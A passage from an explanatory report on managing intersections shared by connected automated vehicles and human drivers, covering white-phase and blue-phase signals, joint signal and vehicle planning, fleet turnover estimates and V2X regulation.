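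The slow drivers also overload the single intersection. With only human drivers, each approach can carry 500 cars an hour, but 850 arrive at the peak. When 75% of the cars are CAVs, capacity is about 890 cars an hour, which is just enough for the peak traffic, so raising the share to 100% brings almost no further improvement.

At low shares of CAVs, close following at ordinary lights may bring gains as large as those from reservations. With 20% CAVs, the extended H-AIM cut delay by 11% to 16%. Half of the maximum improvement that Makahleh and colleagues found would be up to 20% or 16%, depending on the intersection, and would require no intersection manager or new sensors. With only CAVs, however, H-AIM removed about 97% of the delay, far more than close following did. The intersections and traffic levels differ, so the comparison is rough.

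The two gains might also be cumulative. Parks-Young and Sharon assumed that CAVs approach the light the way human drivers do, so their results don't include any benefit from closer following.

### Does every stage of adoption improve on the last?

Dresner and Stone require that their system can be deployed gradually. Performance should improve with each increase in the share of connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) and with each newly equipped intersection, and there should never be a net reason to stop deploying the system.

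The extended H-AIM comes closest to meeting the first part. In the full results, delay falls at almost every step as the share of CAVs grows. The only exceptions are rises of 0.2 seconds at two of the intersections when the share goes from 0% to 1%, and these may not be real rises, because the starting delay at both is a lower bound. But a city would have to pay for the sensors and the manager long before delay fell by much. At a CAV share of 10%, the average vehicle saves only 1.6 to 3 seconds.

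This steady improvement also depends on CAVs driving at least as efficiently as people. When *MIXSim* gave CAVs a time gap of 3.6 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for human drivers, the total time spent on the grid with fixed-time lights rose by 13% as the CAV share went from 25% to 75%. Early automated cars may well be this cautious, and growing delays on the approach roads could then offset a manager's gains at the intersection.

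The claim that each newly equipped intersection helps has less support. The H-AIM studies cover only single intersections. In Patel's simulations of downtown Austin, converting some of the lights sometimes worked better than converting them all.

Dresner and Stone also argue that nobody would have a reason to oppose introducing the system, because human drivers would lose nothing. That is true in their simulations of All-Lanes, but a later switch to Single-Lane would make the remaining human drivers wait longer in light traffic than they do today. Some of them may be unable to afford a CAV.

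## Can automated cars guide human drivers through an intersection?

In simulation, automated cars can guide human drivers through an intersection. A driver stuck behind a CAV has to go at its pace, so a computer that controls the CAV also controls when the cars behind it reach the intersection. Hybrid reservations send CAVs through gaps that human drivers leave. The designs in this section instead put a CAV at the head of a line of human drivers, except for one that sends the two groups through at different times. In the boldest design, human drivers follow a CAV into the intersection while other traffic is still crossing in front of them.

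### A white light that means "follow the car ahead"

*White Phase Intersection Control through Distributed Coordination* (Niroumand, Hajibabai and Hajbabaie, 2022) proposes adding a white light to the usual red, yellow and green. When the light is white, a human driver does whatever the car directly ahead does, while the connected automated vehicles (CAVs) agree by radio on who crosses when. Unlike green, white can be shown to two crossing streets at once.

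The idea dates from 2020, and Niroumand's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Joint Traffic Signal and CAV Trajectory Optimization for Mixed-autonomy Traffic Streams*, describes its successive versions. Unlike most human-driven vehicles in this report, those in the white-phase designs send their positions and speeds by radio.

Three rules determine when a lane gets white:

- White can start only if the first car behind the stop line is a CAV.
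- Once it has started, it can continue even if a human-driven car reaches the front.
- A lane can't have green while a crossing lane has green or white.

A CAV and the cars following it form a group. For two groups *k* and *q* on crossing paths, the planner requires

$$|h_k - F_k| + |e_k - F_k| + |h_q - F_q| + |e_q - F_q| \ge \zeta_k + \zeta_q + 2\rho$$

where *h* and *e* are the positions of a group's front and rear, *F* the position of the conflict point along its lane, *ζ* the length of the group and *ρ* the smallest gap allowed. While group *k* is on the conflict point, its two terms on the left add up to exactly its own length. The inequality then holds only if group *q* is at least *ρ* away.

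Groups in the 2022 tests could be up to 110 metres long. In the planner's model, human drivers travel about 20 metres apart at the speed limit of 13 metres per second (29 mph), so a CAV can lead five of them. The six cars occupy a conflict point for about 8 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a CAV alone.

The planner chooses the lights and the CAVs' accelerations together. Its objective is

$$\min \sum_t \sum_l \sum_i \left(r_l - x_{il}^t\right)$$

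where *x* is the position of car *i* in lane *l* at time *t*, and *r* the point at which cars from that lane leave the area. In words, it minimises the distance that all the cars still have to travel, added up over time. It plans 20 seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

The original version gave the whole problem to one computer, which needed 10 to 115 seconds to solve it in heavy traffic, although the lights were supposed to update every 2 seconds. In the 2022 version, each vehicle's computer solves a small part of the problem and votes on the lights. Votes from delayed cars count for more, and a car that has lost 1 second has twice the weight of one that has lost none. Each car would normally vote for green in its own lane, because under white it has to avoid crossing traffic, so Niroumand and colleagues added a bonus for white to what each car optimises.

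This cut the average computing time to less than 0.2 seconds, although the slowest cases left little time for radio delays. Niroumand's later method tries every feasible plan for the lights and uses a quick approximation for the cars' movements. It takes at most 37 milliseconds.

### How much of the gain comes from the white light?

The 2022 version reduced delay by 40% to 99% compared with an actuated traffic light, depending on the traffic and the share of CAVs. Niroumand gives the total delay for the heaviest of the three traffic levels, over 15 simulated minutes:

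| CAV share of traffic | Total delay (seconds) | Reduction from 0% CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,906 | – |
| 10% | 3,739 | 24% |
| 30% | 2,644 | 46% |
| 50% | 2,374 | 52% |
| 70% | 1,603 | 67% |
| 80% | 1,194 | 76% |
| 90% | 347 | 93% |
| 100% | 85 | 98% |

Nearly half of the reduction occurs by the time CAVs make up 30% of traffic. The white light was seldom on at that share, so most of the early gain must come from other parts of the system. The simulated CAVs react in 0.1 seconds, compared with 1 second for human drivers, and they time their approach to suit the lights.

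The white signal became frequent on crossing streets at 50% CAVs and was the most common signal from 70%. It takes so many CAVs because of the rule about the first car. If CAVs are mixed randomly with other cars, the chance that two crossing lanes both have a CAV in front is the square of the CAV share, or 9% at a share of 30%, 25% at 50% and 81% at 90%. The real figures will differ because the white signal can continue after it has started, but the pattern is similar.

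Niroumand and colleagues also compared their system with one that plans lights and cars together but has no white phase. Adding the white phase reduced delay by 3% to 94%, so its value depends heavily on the circumstances. The large drop between 80% and 90% CAVs suggests that the white phase, like reservations, is most useful when few human drivers are left.

Hajbabaie told Fortune (2024) that 40% to 50% of vehicles would have to drive themselves for the concept to work. The signal's colour doesn't matter, and existing lights could flash red and green together instead, as long as every city used the same one.

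### Has anyone tried it on a road?

The white light was in the news again in December 2026, when the Norwegian article *Vil innføre nytt trafikklys* ("Want to introduce a new traffic light") attributed the proposal to researchers in North Carolina (Johnsen, 2026). They are Hajbabaie's group at North Carolina State University (NC State), which had already publicised the proposal in 2023. Johnsen reports that it would cut delay by 10% if 30% of cars drove themselves.

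That figure, like the others, comes from simulation. There appears to have been no trial on a public road. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *proposed white lights would assist self driving traffic* (2023) mentions tests "at a small scale", but these were tests of the simulation software. In a 2023 NC State press release, Hajbabaie suggested ports for a pilot project.

In March 2024, according to NC State, the group published a version that includes pedestrians, whom its earlier work had left out. Hajbabaie says in Route Fifty's *4th traffic light would benefit pedestrians and drivers* (2024) that the white phase still improves traffic for everyone when pedestrians are included.

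### A blue phase for automated cars only

In 2019, David Rey and Michael Levin proposed a "blue phase" that lets only automated vehicles into the intersection while human drivers wait at a red light. The automated vehicles need their own lanes, because otherwise human drivers at the front of the queue would block them.

Nobody has to follow a car through crossing traffic, but the blue phase takes time away from green. The 60-second light from the first example shows how much. It loses 5 seconds at every change of phase, so a blue phase costs its own length plus another 5 seconds. Suppose the CAVs cross in groups of five, at the average gap of 1.26 seconds calculated earlier from the model by Tachet and colleagues. Suppose also that they use only the blue phase, and that enough of them are always waiting:

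| Blue phase per cycle | Human drivers per hour | CAVs per hour | Total | CAV share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,108 | 476 | 1,584 | 30% |
| 20 seconds | 792 | 952 | 1,744 | 55% |
| 30 seconds | 475 | 1,429 | 1,904 | 75% |

Without a blue phase, the intersection handles about 1,580 cars an hour. So a 10-second blue phase leaves capacity about the same, and a 20-second one raises it by 10%. If there are fewer CAVs than in the last column, part of the blue phase goes unused while human drivers wait at a red light.

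A blue phase makes human drivers wait longer, even when it improves traffic overall. With a 20-second blue phase, each street has 12.5 useful seconds of green per cycle instead of 25. A driver who meets no other traffic would wait 18.8 seconds on average, up from 10.2.

*Shared-phase-dedicated-lane based intersection control with mixed traffic* (2021) avoids the extra phase by giving CAVs their own lane but the same green as everyone else. This saves the lost time, but it gives up the purpose of the blue phase, which was to let CAVs from different directions cross close together.

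### Timing the lights and the cars together

CAVs can also lead human drivers through ordinary green lights. If a CAV slows down early and reaches the stop line just as the light turns green, the cars behind it don't have to stop either, so they lose no time starting up.

*Mixed platoon control of automated and human-driven vehicles at a signalized intersection* (2020) builds on this with a "1 + n" platoon, one CAV and the *n* human drivers behind it. In simulation, planning for the whole platoon worked better than planning for the CAV alone. Suppose, for example, that the light is green for 10 seconds and five human drivers follow a CAV at intervals of 1.6 seconds. If the CAV crosses 4 seconds into the green to reduce its own energy use, the last two drivers miss the light. All five would get through if the CAV crossed within the first 2 seconds.

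The timing of the lights also depends on which cars are coming, so it makes sense to plan the lights and the cars' movements together. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Teaching Cars to Drive*, describe three ways to do this. The lights and cars can learn by trial and error, a single optimization problem can cover both, or one problem can set the lights and a second can plan the cars' movements around them. The first white-phase planner used the single-problem approach, which Tzortzoglou and Beaver (2025), in *Mixed Traffic*, consider too slow for real-time use, especially with many vehicles. That planner's computing times support their view.

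Tzortzoglou, Zhu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic*, split the problem in two. The first part sets the lights. For each phase *h* in the plan, the controller chooses how many vehicles *n* to let through from each road *l*, and the green lasts long enough for the busiest road in that phase:

$$\eta_h = h_f \max_l n_{l,h} + \varepsilon_h$$

Here *h*_f is the headway of a moving queue and *ε* the lost time. If seven cars are waiting on one road and four on the opposite one, with a headway of 1.9 seconds and 2 seconds lost, the green lasts 15.3 seconds. The controller chooses the numbers that minimise the delay caused by the lights:

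$$\min_n \sum_l \sum_i \left(t_{i,l}^{\text{sig}}(n) - t_{i,l}^{\text{free}}\right)$$

where the first time is when car *i* would cross under this plan and the second is when it would cross if its light were always green. The plan covers two cycles, but the controller can change only the second. The first is already fixed, so that CAVs can rely on it.

The second part plans each CAV's approach. The car takes the earliest crossing time that meets three conditions:

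$$t_i = \min\{\,t \in G_i : t \ge \max(t_i^{\min},\ t_{i-1} + T)\,\}$$

The light has to be green (*G*ᵢ is the set of green times), the car has to be able to get there by then, and it has to stay a time *T* behind the car in front. The car then chooses its acceleration to minimise the same measure of energy use as in the 2018 design by Malikopoulos, Cassandras and Zhang, while keeping a safe distance from the car in front:

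$$p_{i-1} - p_i \ge s_0 + v_i T$$

where *p* is position, *v* speed and *s*₀ the gap between stationary cars.

The lights determine when cars can cross, and the positions of the approaching cars determine the next plan for the lights. Tzortzoglou and colleagues added a layer above this intersection control that chooses routes for the CAVs. They tested the whole system on a simulated network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way links. Route choice and intersection control together did significantly better than either alone.

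This approach is weakest when a human driver is in front of the CAV, because the CAV can slow the drivers behind it but can only predict when the one ahead will cross. Tzortzoglou and colleagues make this prediction with a standard model of human driving and warn that actual times may differ. In *Safety-Aware and Data-Driven Predictive Control for Connected Automated Vehicles* (Mahbub, Le and Malikopoulos, 2022), the CAV estimates how the particular driver ahead drives, and keeps updating that estimate, so that it doesn't hit a car that brakes sharply for a yellow light.

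If the prediction fails, the CAV needs a quick way to check whether it can still make the green. Tzortzoglou and Beaver derive one from the car's speed *v*, its distance Δ*p* from the light, the time Δ*t* left and its strongest acceleration *u*:

$$v \ge \frac{\Delta p}{\Delta t} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\,\Delta t$$

To reach a light before its last 4 seconds of green run out, a car that is 60 metres away and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared must already be travelling at 11 metres per second or more. The controller turns this condition into a limit on the car's acceleration, which the car can recalculate at every moment without replanning its whole approach. The design assumes that messages from the light arrive without appreciable noise or delay.

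### Robot vehicles where there are no lights

Dawei Wang, Weizi Li and colleagues removed the traffic lights and let a few automated "robot vehicles" regulate the other traffic. They trained the robot vehicles by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns from rewards. Each robot vehicle near the intersection decides whether to stop or go, based on the queues and waiting times in each direction. When it stops, it holds back the vehicles behind it, which leaves room for crossing traffic.

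In 2023 simulations, congestion formed at 200 vehicles an hour when all the drivers were human. When 5% of the vehicles were robot vehicles, there was no congestion even at 700 an hour. Average waiting times were shorter than with traffic lights only when robot vehicles made up more than 60% of traffic.

The 5% result is less impressive than it looks. At 700 vehicles an hour, 5% is one robot vehicle every 103 seconds across all directions. Such a large effect from so few vehicles suggests that the simulated human drivers were very bad at taking turns. In the simulations by VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, an ordinary four-way stop handled about 1,260 cars an hour, six times the level at which Wang and colleagues' human drivers got stuck. The layouts differ, but a few stop signs might have solved much of the problem. The 60% threshold is more useful than the 5% result to a city that already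 has traffic lights.

A newer system applies reinforcement learning to the lights instead. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, report 24% less delay than with traditional methods at a simulated four-way intersection. Their controller also pays a penalty for treating the two groups unequally:

$$F = \frac{|d_H - d_C|}{\max(d_H, d_C)}$$

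where *d*_H is the average wait of human drivers and *d*_C that of CAVs. They report an improved "fairness ratio" of 1.59. If this is the wait of human drivers divided by that of CAVs, people still waited 59% longer.

### Would people follow?

Sekar and Nezamoddini include red-light violations in their model because human compliance is "neither guaranteed nor uniform". Among the other designs, the white phase depends most on compliance, and joint timing of lights and CAVs depends on it least, since drivers only have to obey a light and avoid hitting the car ahead.

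In the 2022 tests, a crossing group could come within 12 metres of a conflict point while the last car of another group was still there. At the speed limit, a car covers that distance in less than a second. The simulated cars could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so the crossing CAV would need 24 metres to stop. If the last driver saw the CAV coming and hesitated, the CAV might not be able to avoid a crash.

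Safety software found no near-collisions in these tests, but the simulated drivers were never frightened by crossing traffic and never misread the light, as real drivers occasionally would. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, 70% of them CAVs, an intersection serves 540 human drivers an hour. If one in a thousand misunderstood the white light, there would be a mistake about every two hours.

The white light can stay on when a human-driven car reaches the front, so even a careful driver who has fallen behind could be confused by a white light with no car to follow. An old car without a radio would also be a problem for the planner, because it adds about 20 metres to a moving group, which is more than the 12-metre gap. Roadside sensors would have to detect it.

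Giving drivers direct instructions would remove some of the guesswork. *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this at an intersection without lights, using a display in each human-driven car. In simulation, the strategy reduced travel time and stops compared with two earlier ones. But it assumes that drivers keep to the route they have announced, that every car has a radio and that no message is late or lost.

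### Would a marker light help?

A driver at a white light doesn't need to recognise a CAV, because the rule is the same whichever vehicle is in front. Recognising one matters more without lights, where a driver has to guess why the car ahead has stopped at an apparently clear intersection.

In October 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a standard for lights that would help police and other road users tell self-driving vehicles from human-driven ones. A self-driving vehicle would have one or two cyan lamps on the front, sides and rear, at least 15 inches above the ground, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026). The proposal would amend Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108 (O'Neill, *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*, 2026). NHTSA is still collecting comments,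 and such proposals often take several months or more to become final.

The lamps would be optional, so a car without them could still be driving itself. They also wouldn't show whether a car is connected, and only a connected car can negotiate a crossing for the human drivers behind it. NC State's *Self-Driving Cars Can Make Traffic Slower* reports that unconnected automated cars can lengthen travel times at intersections because of their safety margins. A cyan light could therefore belong to a connected automated car with an agreed crossing time or to a cautious, unconnected robotaxi without one.

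Marker lights could also help people exploit that caution. In the Dutch experiment described earlier, drivers cut in front of automated cars, which is easier if they can spot one from a distance. A driver who expects a CAV to brake might run the end of a white phase, or cross in front of a robot vehicle that has just started to move. The white-phase tests couldn't show the effects of cutting in, because no vehicles changed lanes near the intersection.

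Researchers could study much of this without putting anyone at risk. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos describe a virtual-reality setup at Cornell University in which people wear a headset and drive in simulated traffic. Researchers could use it to measure how many drivers follow a CAV when they see another car coming from the side, and whether they behave differently if the CAV has a cyan light.

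## How long will automated and human-driven vehicles share the road?

Automated and human-driven vehicles will probably share ordinary roads until at least the 2060s, because cars last a long time. If every new car sold in the United States from 2035 on were self-driving, self-driving cars would make up 90% of the fleet in about 2062 and 99% in about 2081. An intersection manager could coordinate them only if they also had radios and a shared set of messages, which few cars have now.

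### Where things stand in late 2026

Robotaxis are the closest thing on public roads to the cars in these designs. Waymo, the largest US operator, has about 4,000 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Stumpf also gives a reported target of 8,000 for the end of 2026 in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The country has about 289 million cars and light trucks, so Waymo operates about one in 72,000 of them. If it meets its 2027 target, it will operate about one in 14,500.

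Waymo's share of trips is higher, at roughly one in 8,700. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, and the AAA Foundation estimated that Americans made 227 billion driving trips in 2022, or about 4.4 billion a week.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. China had 353 million cars, vans and trucks at the end of 2024, so even 10,000 robotaxis would be one vehicle in 35,000.

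San Francisco has one of the highest concentrations of robotaxis anywhere. Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the region, according to a Bloomberg breakdown cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The city has roughly 400,000 registered cars, so the robotaxis would be about 0.3% of the total if they all stayed within the city limits.

But a robotaxi is in use all day. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), and had about 2,150 cars there. That is around 170 miles per car per day, compared with 31 for an average US vehicle. Counted by miles, robotaxis would make up about 1.6% of San Francisco's traffic, but the true share must be lower because the service area extends to San José and commuters bring in many cars from elsewhere. Even at 1.6%, only about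 15% of groups of ten vehicles would include a robotaxi, and practically none would consist entirely of robotaxis.

Growth has been uneven. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and another tried the next day to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them. The company still serves 15 cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

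Waymo's California rides dipped during an earlier freeway pause, which ended in late July. By September they had risen to a record of about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year before. If Waymo's national total also grew by 50% a year, it would take about 17 years to reach a tenth of today's driving trips. Expansion to new cities could speed this up, and further restrictions could slow it down.

### How fast can the fleet turn over?

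A robotaxi company can buy thousands of cars in a year, but most vehicles belong to people who keep them for much longer. These are approximate figures for 2024 and 2025:

| Region | Vehicles in use | New vehicles sold per year | Years of sales needed to equal the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (cars and light trucks) | 289 million | 16 million | 18 |
| European Union (cars) | 256 million | 10.6 million | 24 |
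| China (cars, vans and trucks) | 353 million | 25.6 million | 14 |

China's fleet is still growing, so new technology can spread there faster than in the other two.

If the US fleet stays the same size, the average vehicle lasts 18 years. But some cars go to the scrapyard after a crash in their first year and others run for forty, and the long-lived ones delay the end of the transition. Let *μ* be the average lifetime and *S*(*a*) the share of vehicles that survive to age *a*. If every new vehicle is automated from a given year, the automated share of the fleet *t* years later is

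$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\mu}\int_0^t S(a)\,da$$

The average age of the vehicles on the road shows how much lifetimes vary. In a steady fleet it is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{\mu}{2}\,(1 + c^2)$$

where *c* is the standard deviation of lifetimes divided by their mean. The data company S&P Global Mobility put the average age of US light vehicles at 12.8 years in 2025, which makes *c* about 0.65. The middle row below uses a Weibull curve, a standard model of how long machines last, with that spread. The other two rows are extremes:

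| Which vehicles do owners scrap? | Average age this implies | Years until 90% automated | Years until 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the oldest | 9 years | 16 | 18 |
| A mix that fits the real average age | 12.8 years | 27 | 46 |
| Any vehicle, regardless of age | 18 years | 42 | 83 |

The top row comes from dividing the fleet by annual sales, a common method that greatly underestimates how long the transition takes. Several of the hybrid designs bring their largest gains only beyond the 90% mark, and reaching 99% from there takes another 19 years.

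A sudden switch in all new sales is also unrealistic. If the automated share of sales rose steadily from zero in 2035 to 100% in 2055, the fleet would be 90% automated in about 2074.

Robotaxis could shorten the wait because they drive more miles than private cars, which makes their share of traffic larger than their share of vehicles. If every self-driving car covered as many miles as Waymo's do now, self-driving cars would make up 90% of traffic when they were about 63% of vehicles. They would also wear out sooner, so newer models would replace them faster. Privately owned automated cars would have neither effect. However, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California last quarter were driven without a rider, so part of the robotaxis' share of traffic is extra traffic that doesn't replace human driving.

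### What have forecasters expected?

*Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Ahnan and Yun, 2026) repeats a common forecast that automated vehicles will have a market penetration of 24% to 87% by 2045. It cites no source, but the forecast almost certainly comes from Prateek Bansal and Kara Kockelman, who predicted in 2017 that 24.8% to 87.2% of privately owned US light vehicles would be able to drive themselves by 2045.

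Bansal and Kockelman asked 2,167 Americans what they would pay for the technology and simulated households' purchases over 30 years. In the low scenario, the price falls by 5% a year and people's willingness to pay stays the same. In the high scenario, the price falls by 10% a year and willingness to pay rises by 10% a year. By the end of the high scenario, the technology is 96% cheaper and people are willing to pay 17 times as much for it.

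The top of that range can no longer be reached unless people scrap working cars early. Even if every new car sold in the US from January 2027 drove itself, the formula above would give an automated share of about 74% at the start of 2045. The bottom of the range is still possible, but reaching it would take the equivalent of nearly five years of selling only automated cars before then.

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute bases his forecasts partly on how long earlier technologies, such as automatic transmissions and airbags, took to spread. He expects most of the benefits to become significant only when automated vehicles are common and affordable, probably in the 2040s to 2060s. His timeline is more consistent with the rate at which vehicles are replaced than the forecast of 87% by 2045.

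The dates of some bolder forecasts have already passed. In 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years, and that private car ownership would nearly end in major US cities by 2025. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Both men were promoting their own companies. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX forecast that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030. Reaching that share in the four years left would require growth far beyond anything Waymo has planned.

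Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers every day, so those misses don't prove that progress will stay slow. But even with cars that work, manufacturers still have to build tens of millions of them, and owners have to give up their old ones.

### Automated doesn't mean cooperative

Almost no vehicles on the road today can take instructions from an intersection manager. Even robotaxis drive by their own sensors, and no operator appears to have announced cars that accept a crossing time from roadside equipment.

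Driverless cars do communicate with their own companies. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Since July 2026, California law has also required operators to direct their cars out of an area, or around it, within two minutes of a message from an emergency official. A public authority can therefore direct a fleet through its operator, but an intersection manager needs an answer about a hundred times faster. *Crossroads+* allowed 1.1 seconds for the whole exchange.

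The two November incidents on California's freeways show how a robotaxi can miss instructions meant for human drivers. A radio message might have kept the cars out of the construction zone and behind the highway patrol. This would have required a roadside transmitter and software in the cars to act on the message.

Cars that have V2X mostly use it to broadcast their position and speed. Boban and colleagues note that this works well only if most vehicles do it. Engineers are still designing a service that would let vehicles exchange their planned paths, which is closer to what a reservation needs.

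Few cars or traffic signals have vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radios. Volkswagen has sold more than a million cars with them in Europe, starting with the Golf it launched in 2019, but that is less than 1% of the EU's cars. China had more than 8,700 roadside units by mid-2024. In the United States, only a small minority of the more than 300,000 traffic signals have V2X radios.

### What do the rules require?

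In January 2017 NHTSA proposed requiring a V2X radio in every new car, with a phase-in expected to run from 2021 to 2023. It withdrew the proposal in 2023. If the phase-in had gone ahead, about a quarter of US vehicles would have a radio by now.

In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the 75 megahertz set aside for V2X to Wi-Fi and other uses, and chose a cellular standard for the remainder. In 2024 it gave users of the older standard two years to switch or shut down. The same year, the Department of Transportation set a goal of equipping a quarter of the signalised intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas with V2X by 2028, but no law requires cities to meet it.

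The European Commission tried to set a common standard for vehicle radios in 2019, but member states rejected it, largely because it favoured a Wi-Fi-based radio over a cellular one. The EU's 2023 law on intelligent transport systems makes governments share more road data but doesn't require carmakers to fit radios. Rules from 2022 allowed the approval of up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year.

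China comes closest to equipping roads and vehicles at the same time. In July 2024, five ministries chose 20 cities and groups of cities to pilot "vehicle-road-cloud integration". The targets include connecting at least 90% of the pilot areas' traffic signals to a network and fitting radios to half of new buses, taxis and official cars. If the cities meet these targets, many Chinese intersections will be able to send messages to cars, but that is still a long way from assigning each car a crossing time.

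Recent US proposals deal with a more immediate problem. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the city's mayor has asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. A reliable way for officials to direct robotaxis would also be useful for intersection management, but clearing a path for a fire engine doesn't require an intersection manager.

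### Who goes first?

A city gains little from an intersection manager until many cars can use it, but car buyers get little benefit from that capability until the city has built one.

In Parks-Young and Sharon's simulations of State Street in Utah, a CAV share of 10% saved the average vehicle 1.6 seconds. At an intersection with 20,000 vehicles a day, that adds up to about 9 hours daily. If an hour is worth $20, the saving is about $65,000 a year, which might well pay for the equipment. If the CAV share were 0.1% and the saving shrank in proportion, it would be about $650 a year.

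Buyers also seem to have little to gain while few intersections have managers. If a driver passes 20 traffic lights a day and a reservation would save 10 seconds at each, the driver would save more than three minutes a day with managers at every intersection, but only two seconds with managers at 1% of them. Boban and colleagues acknowledge that money spent on V2X today may not pay off in the short term.

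Automated cars could also increase delays until enough of them are on the road. Ahnan and Yun simulated cautious automated cars on a toll road in Jakarta. Average delay rose from 54 seconds with only human drivers to 91 seconds when 10% of cars were automated. It returned to about the starting level at 40% and fell to 16 seconds at 90%. The simulation assumed that human drivers leave a time gap of 5 seconds, far longer than people normally do, so the exact numbers are not a reliable guide to real traffic. But *MIXSim* also found that overcautious automated cars add delay, and a city where congestion is growing may be reluctant to spend money on helping automated cars.

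A large fleet could break the deadlock. Waymo could decide to equip all its cars in San Francisco at once, and each would pass far more traffic lights in a day than a private car does. Only one company and one city would have to agree. But a company that wants to open in dozens of cities has good reason to build cars that work without any city's help.

Another way to start is with services that are useful immediately. Utah's transport department fitted radios to buses and traffic lights along a road in the Salt Lake City area so that late buses could request a longer green light. The public pays for both the buses and the lights, so installing radios in one doesn't have to wait for the other. Boban and colleagues favour sharing sensor data, which is useful even when few cars have radios. Once radios are installed for one of these purposes, using them for reservations adds less cost.

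### Mandates, retrofits and bans

A mandate would end the buyers' side of the standoff by requiring radios in new cars. NHTSA estimated in 2017 that a radio would add between $135 and $301 to the cost of a new car. By the replacement formula, about 26% of US vehicles would have one five years after a full mandate and 49% after ten. But regulators may choose the wrong radio. Had NHTSA's proposal taken effect on schedule, millions of US cars might now carry equipment for a standard that the FCC is shutting down.

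Retrofits would be quicker. At $300 each, radios for all 289 million vehicles would cost about $87 billion, before installation. Making older cars self-driving would be expensive, but it may not be necessary. In simulations by Au and colleagues, a radio and some driver assistance were enough to cut delay considerably, at least with drivers who controlled their cars well. But owners would have to accept a device that reports their movements, and those who refused would be the drivers whose data was most important to the intersection manager.

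For intersections, requiring cars to be connected looks more useful in the near term than pushing to automate them. The requirement should probably specify what the messages must achieve and leave the choice of radio open, though that makes it harder to ensure that different makes of car can work together.

Restricting human driving is the only way to reach 100% automation without waiting for the last old car to wear out. Litman thinks some benefits may require such restrictions. Supporters can argue that a few human drivers delay everyone else and that people cause most crashes. Opponents can reply that driving is how many people get to work, and that a ban would fall mainly on those who can't afford a newer car. When the US fleet reached 90% automation, the remaining 29 million human-driven vehicles would all be at least 27 years old.

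A government could buy them out for $290 billion, at $10,000 each. The "cash for clunkers" programme of 2009 took about 680,000 cars off American roads for roughly $3 billion, so a buyout would involve more than 40 times as many cars. A ban on a few streets would cost far less and affect fewer people, and a city could introduce one without waiting for the rest of the country.

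## Where could such control work first?

Collision-free control could work first on private sites where one company runs every vehicle and keeps other traffic out. In container terminals, mines and warehouses, central computers already control which driverless vehicle goes first. On public roads, the easiest place to start is probably a small intersection where connected automated vehicles sometimes give way to each other and everyone else follows the usual rules. Researchers have tried this in Germany with three cars.

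### What makes a place suitable?

A site can reach 100% penetration long before the national fleet does if it meets five conditions:

- One company operates all the vehicles, or a binding standard makes them all obey the same messages.
- A gate keeps out vehicles that don't take part.
- People on foot stay out or have their own paths.
- The vehicles move slowly.
- The operator can stop everything without causing a crash or trapping anyone.

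Low speed makes the last condition much easier to meet. A vehicle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 8 metres from 25 km/h. If every vehicle always has enough reserved floor ahead of it to stop, all of them can stop at once.

### Container terminals

Tuas Port in Singapore has more than 300 automated guided vehicles (AGVs) at 11 berths, according to Automotive Logistics. These driverless vehicles carry containers between the ships and the storage yard. DredgeWire's *largest automated port will handle 65 million containers per year* gives an older count of just over 200 and a top speed of 25 km/h. Singapore's Ministry of Transport says in *Automated & autonomous vehicles* that the AGVs follow fixed tracks, using radio tags. The port authority, MPA, plans for staff to manage these operations remotely from one control centre, according to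 its *A New Chapter*.

The simplest way to allocate a crossing is for the computer to divide the floor into zones and lock each zone to one vehicle at a time. *Hybrid quantum-classical computation for automatic guided vehicles scheduling* (2023) uses this rule in its model of a working factory, and also requires a minimum time between one AGV leaving a zone and the next entering.

Zone locking prevents collisions, but it doesn't plan ahead. In *Conflict-free Vehicle Routing*, Klimm, Gawrilow and colleagues studied a system that chooses routes without considering time and relies on reservations along the way to keep vehicles apart. Such a system can cause congestion or leave vehicles waiting for each other forever.

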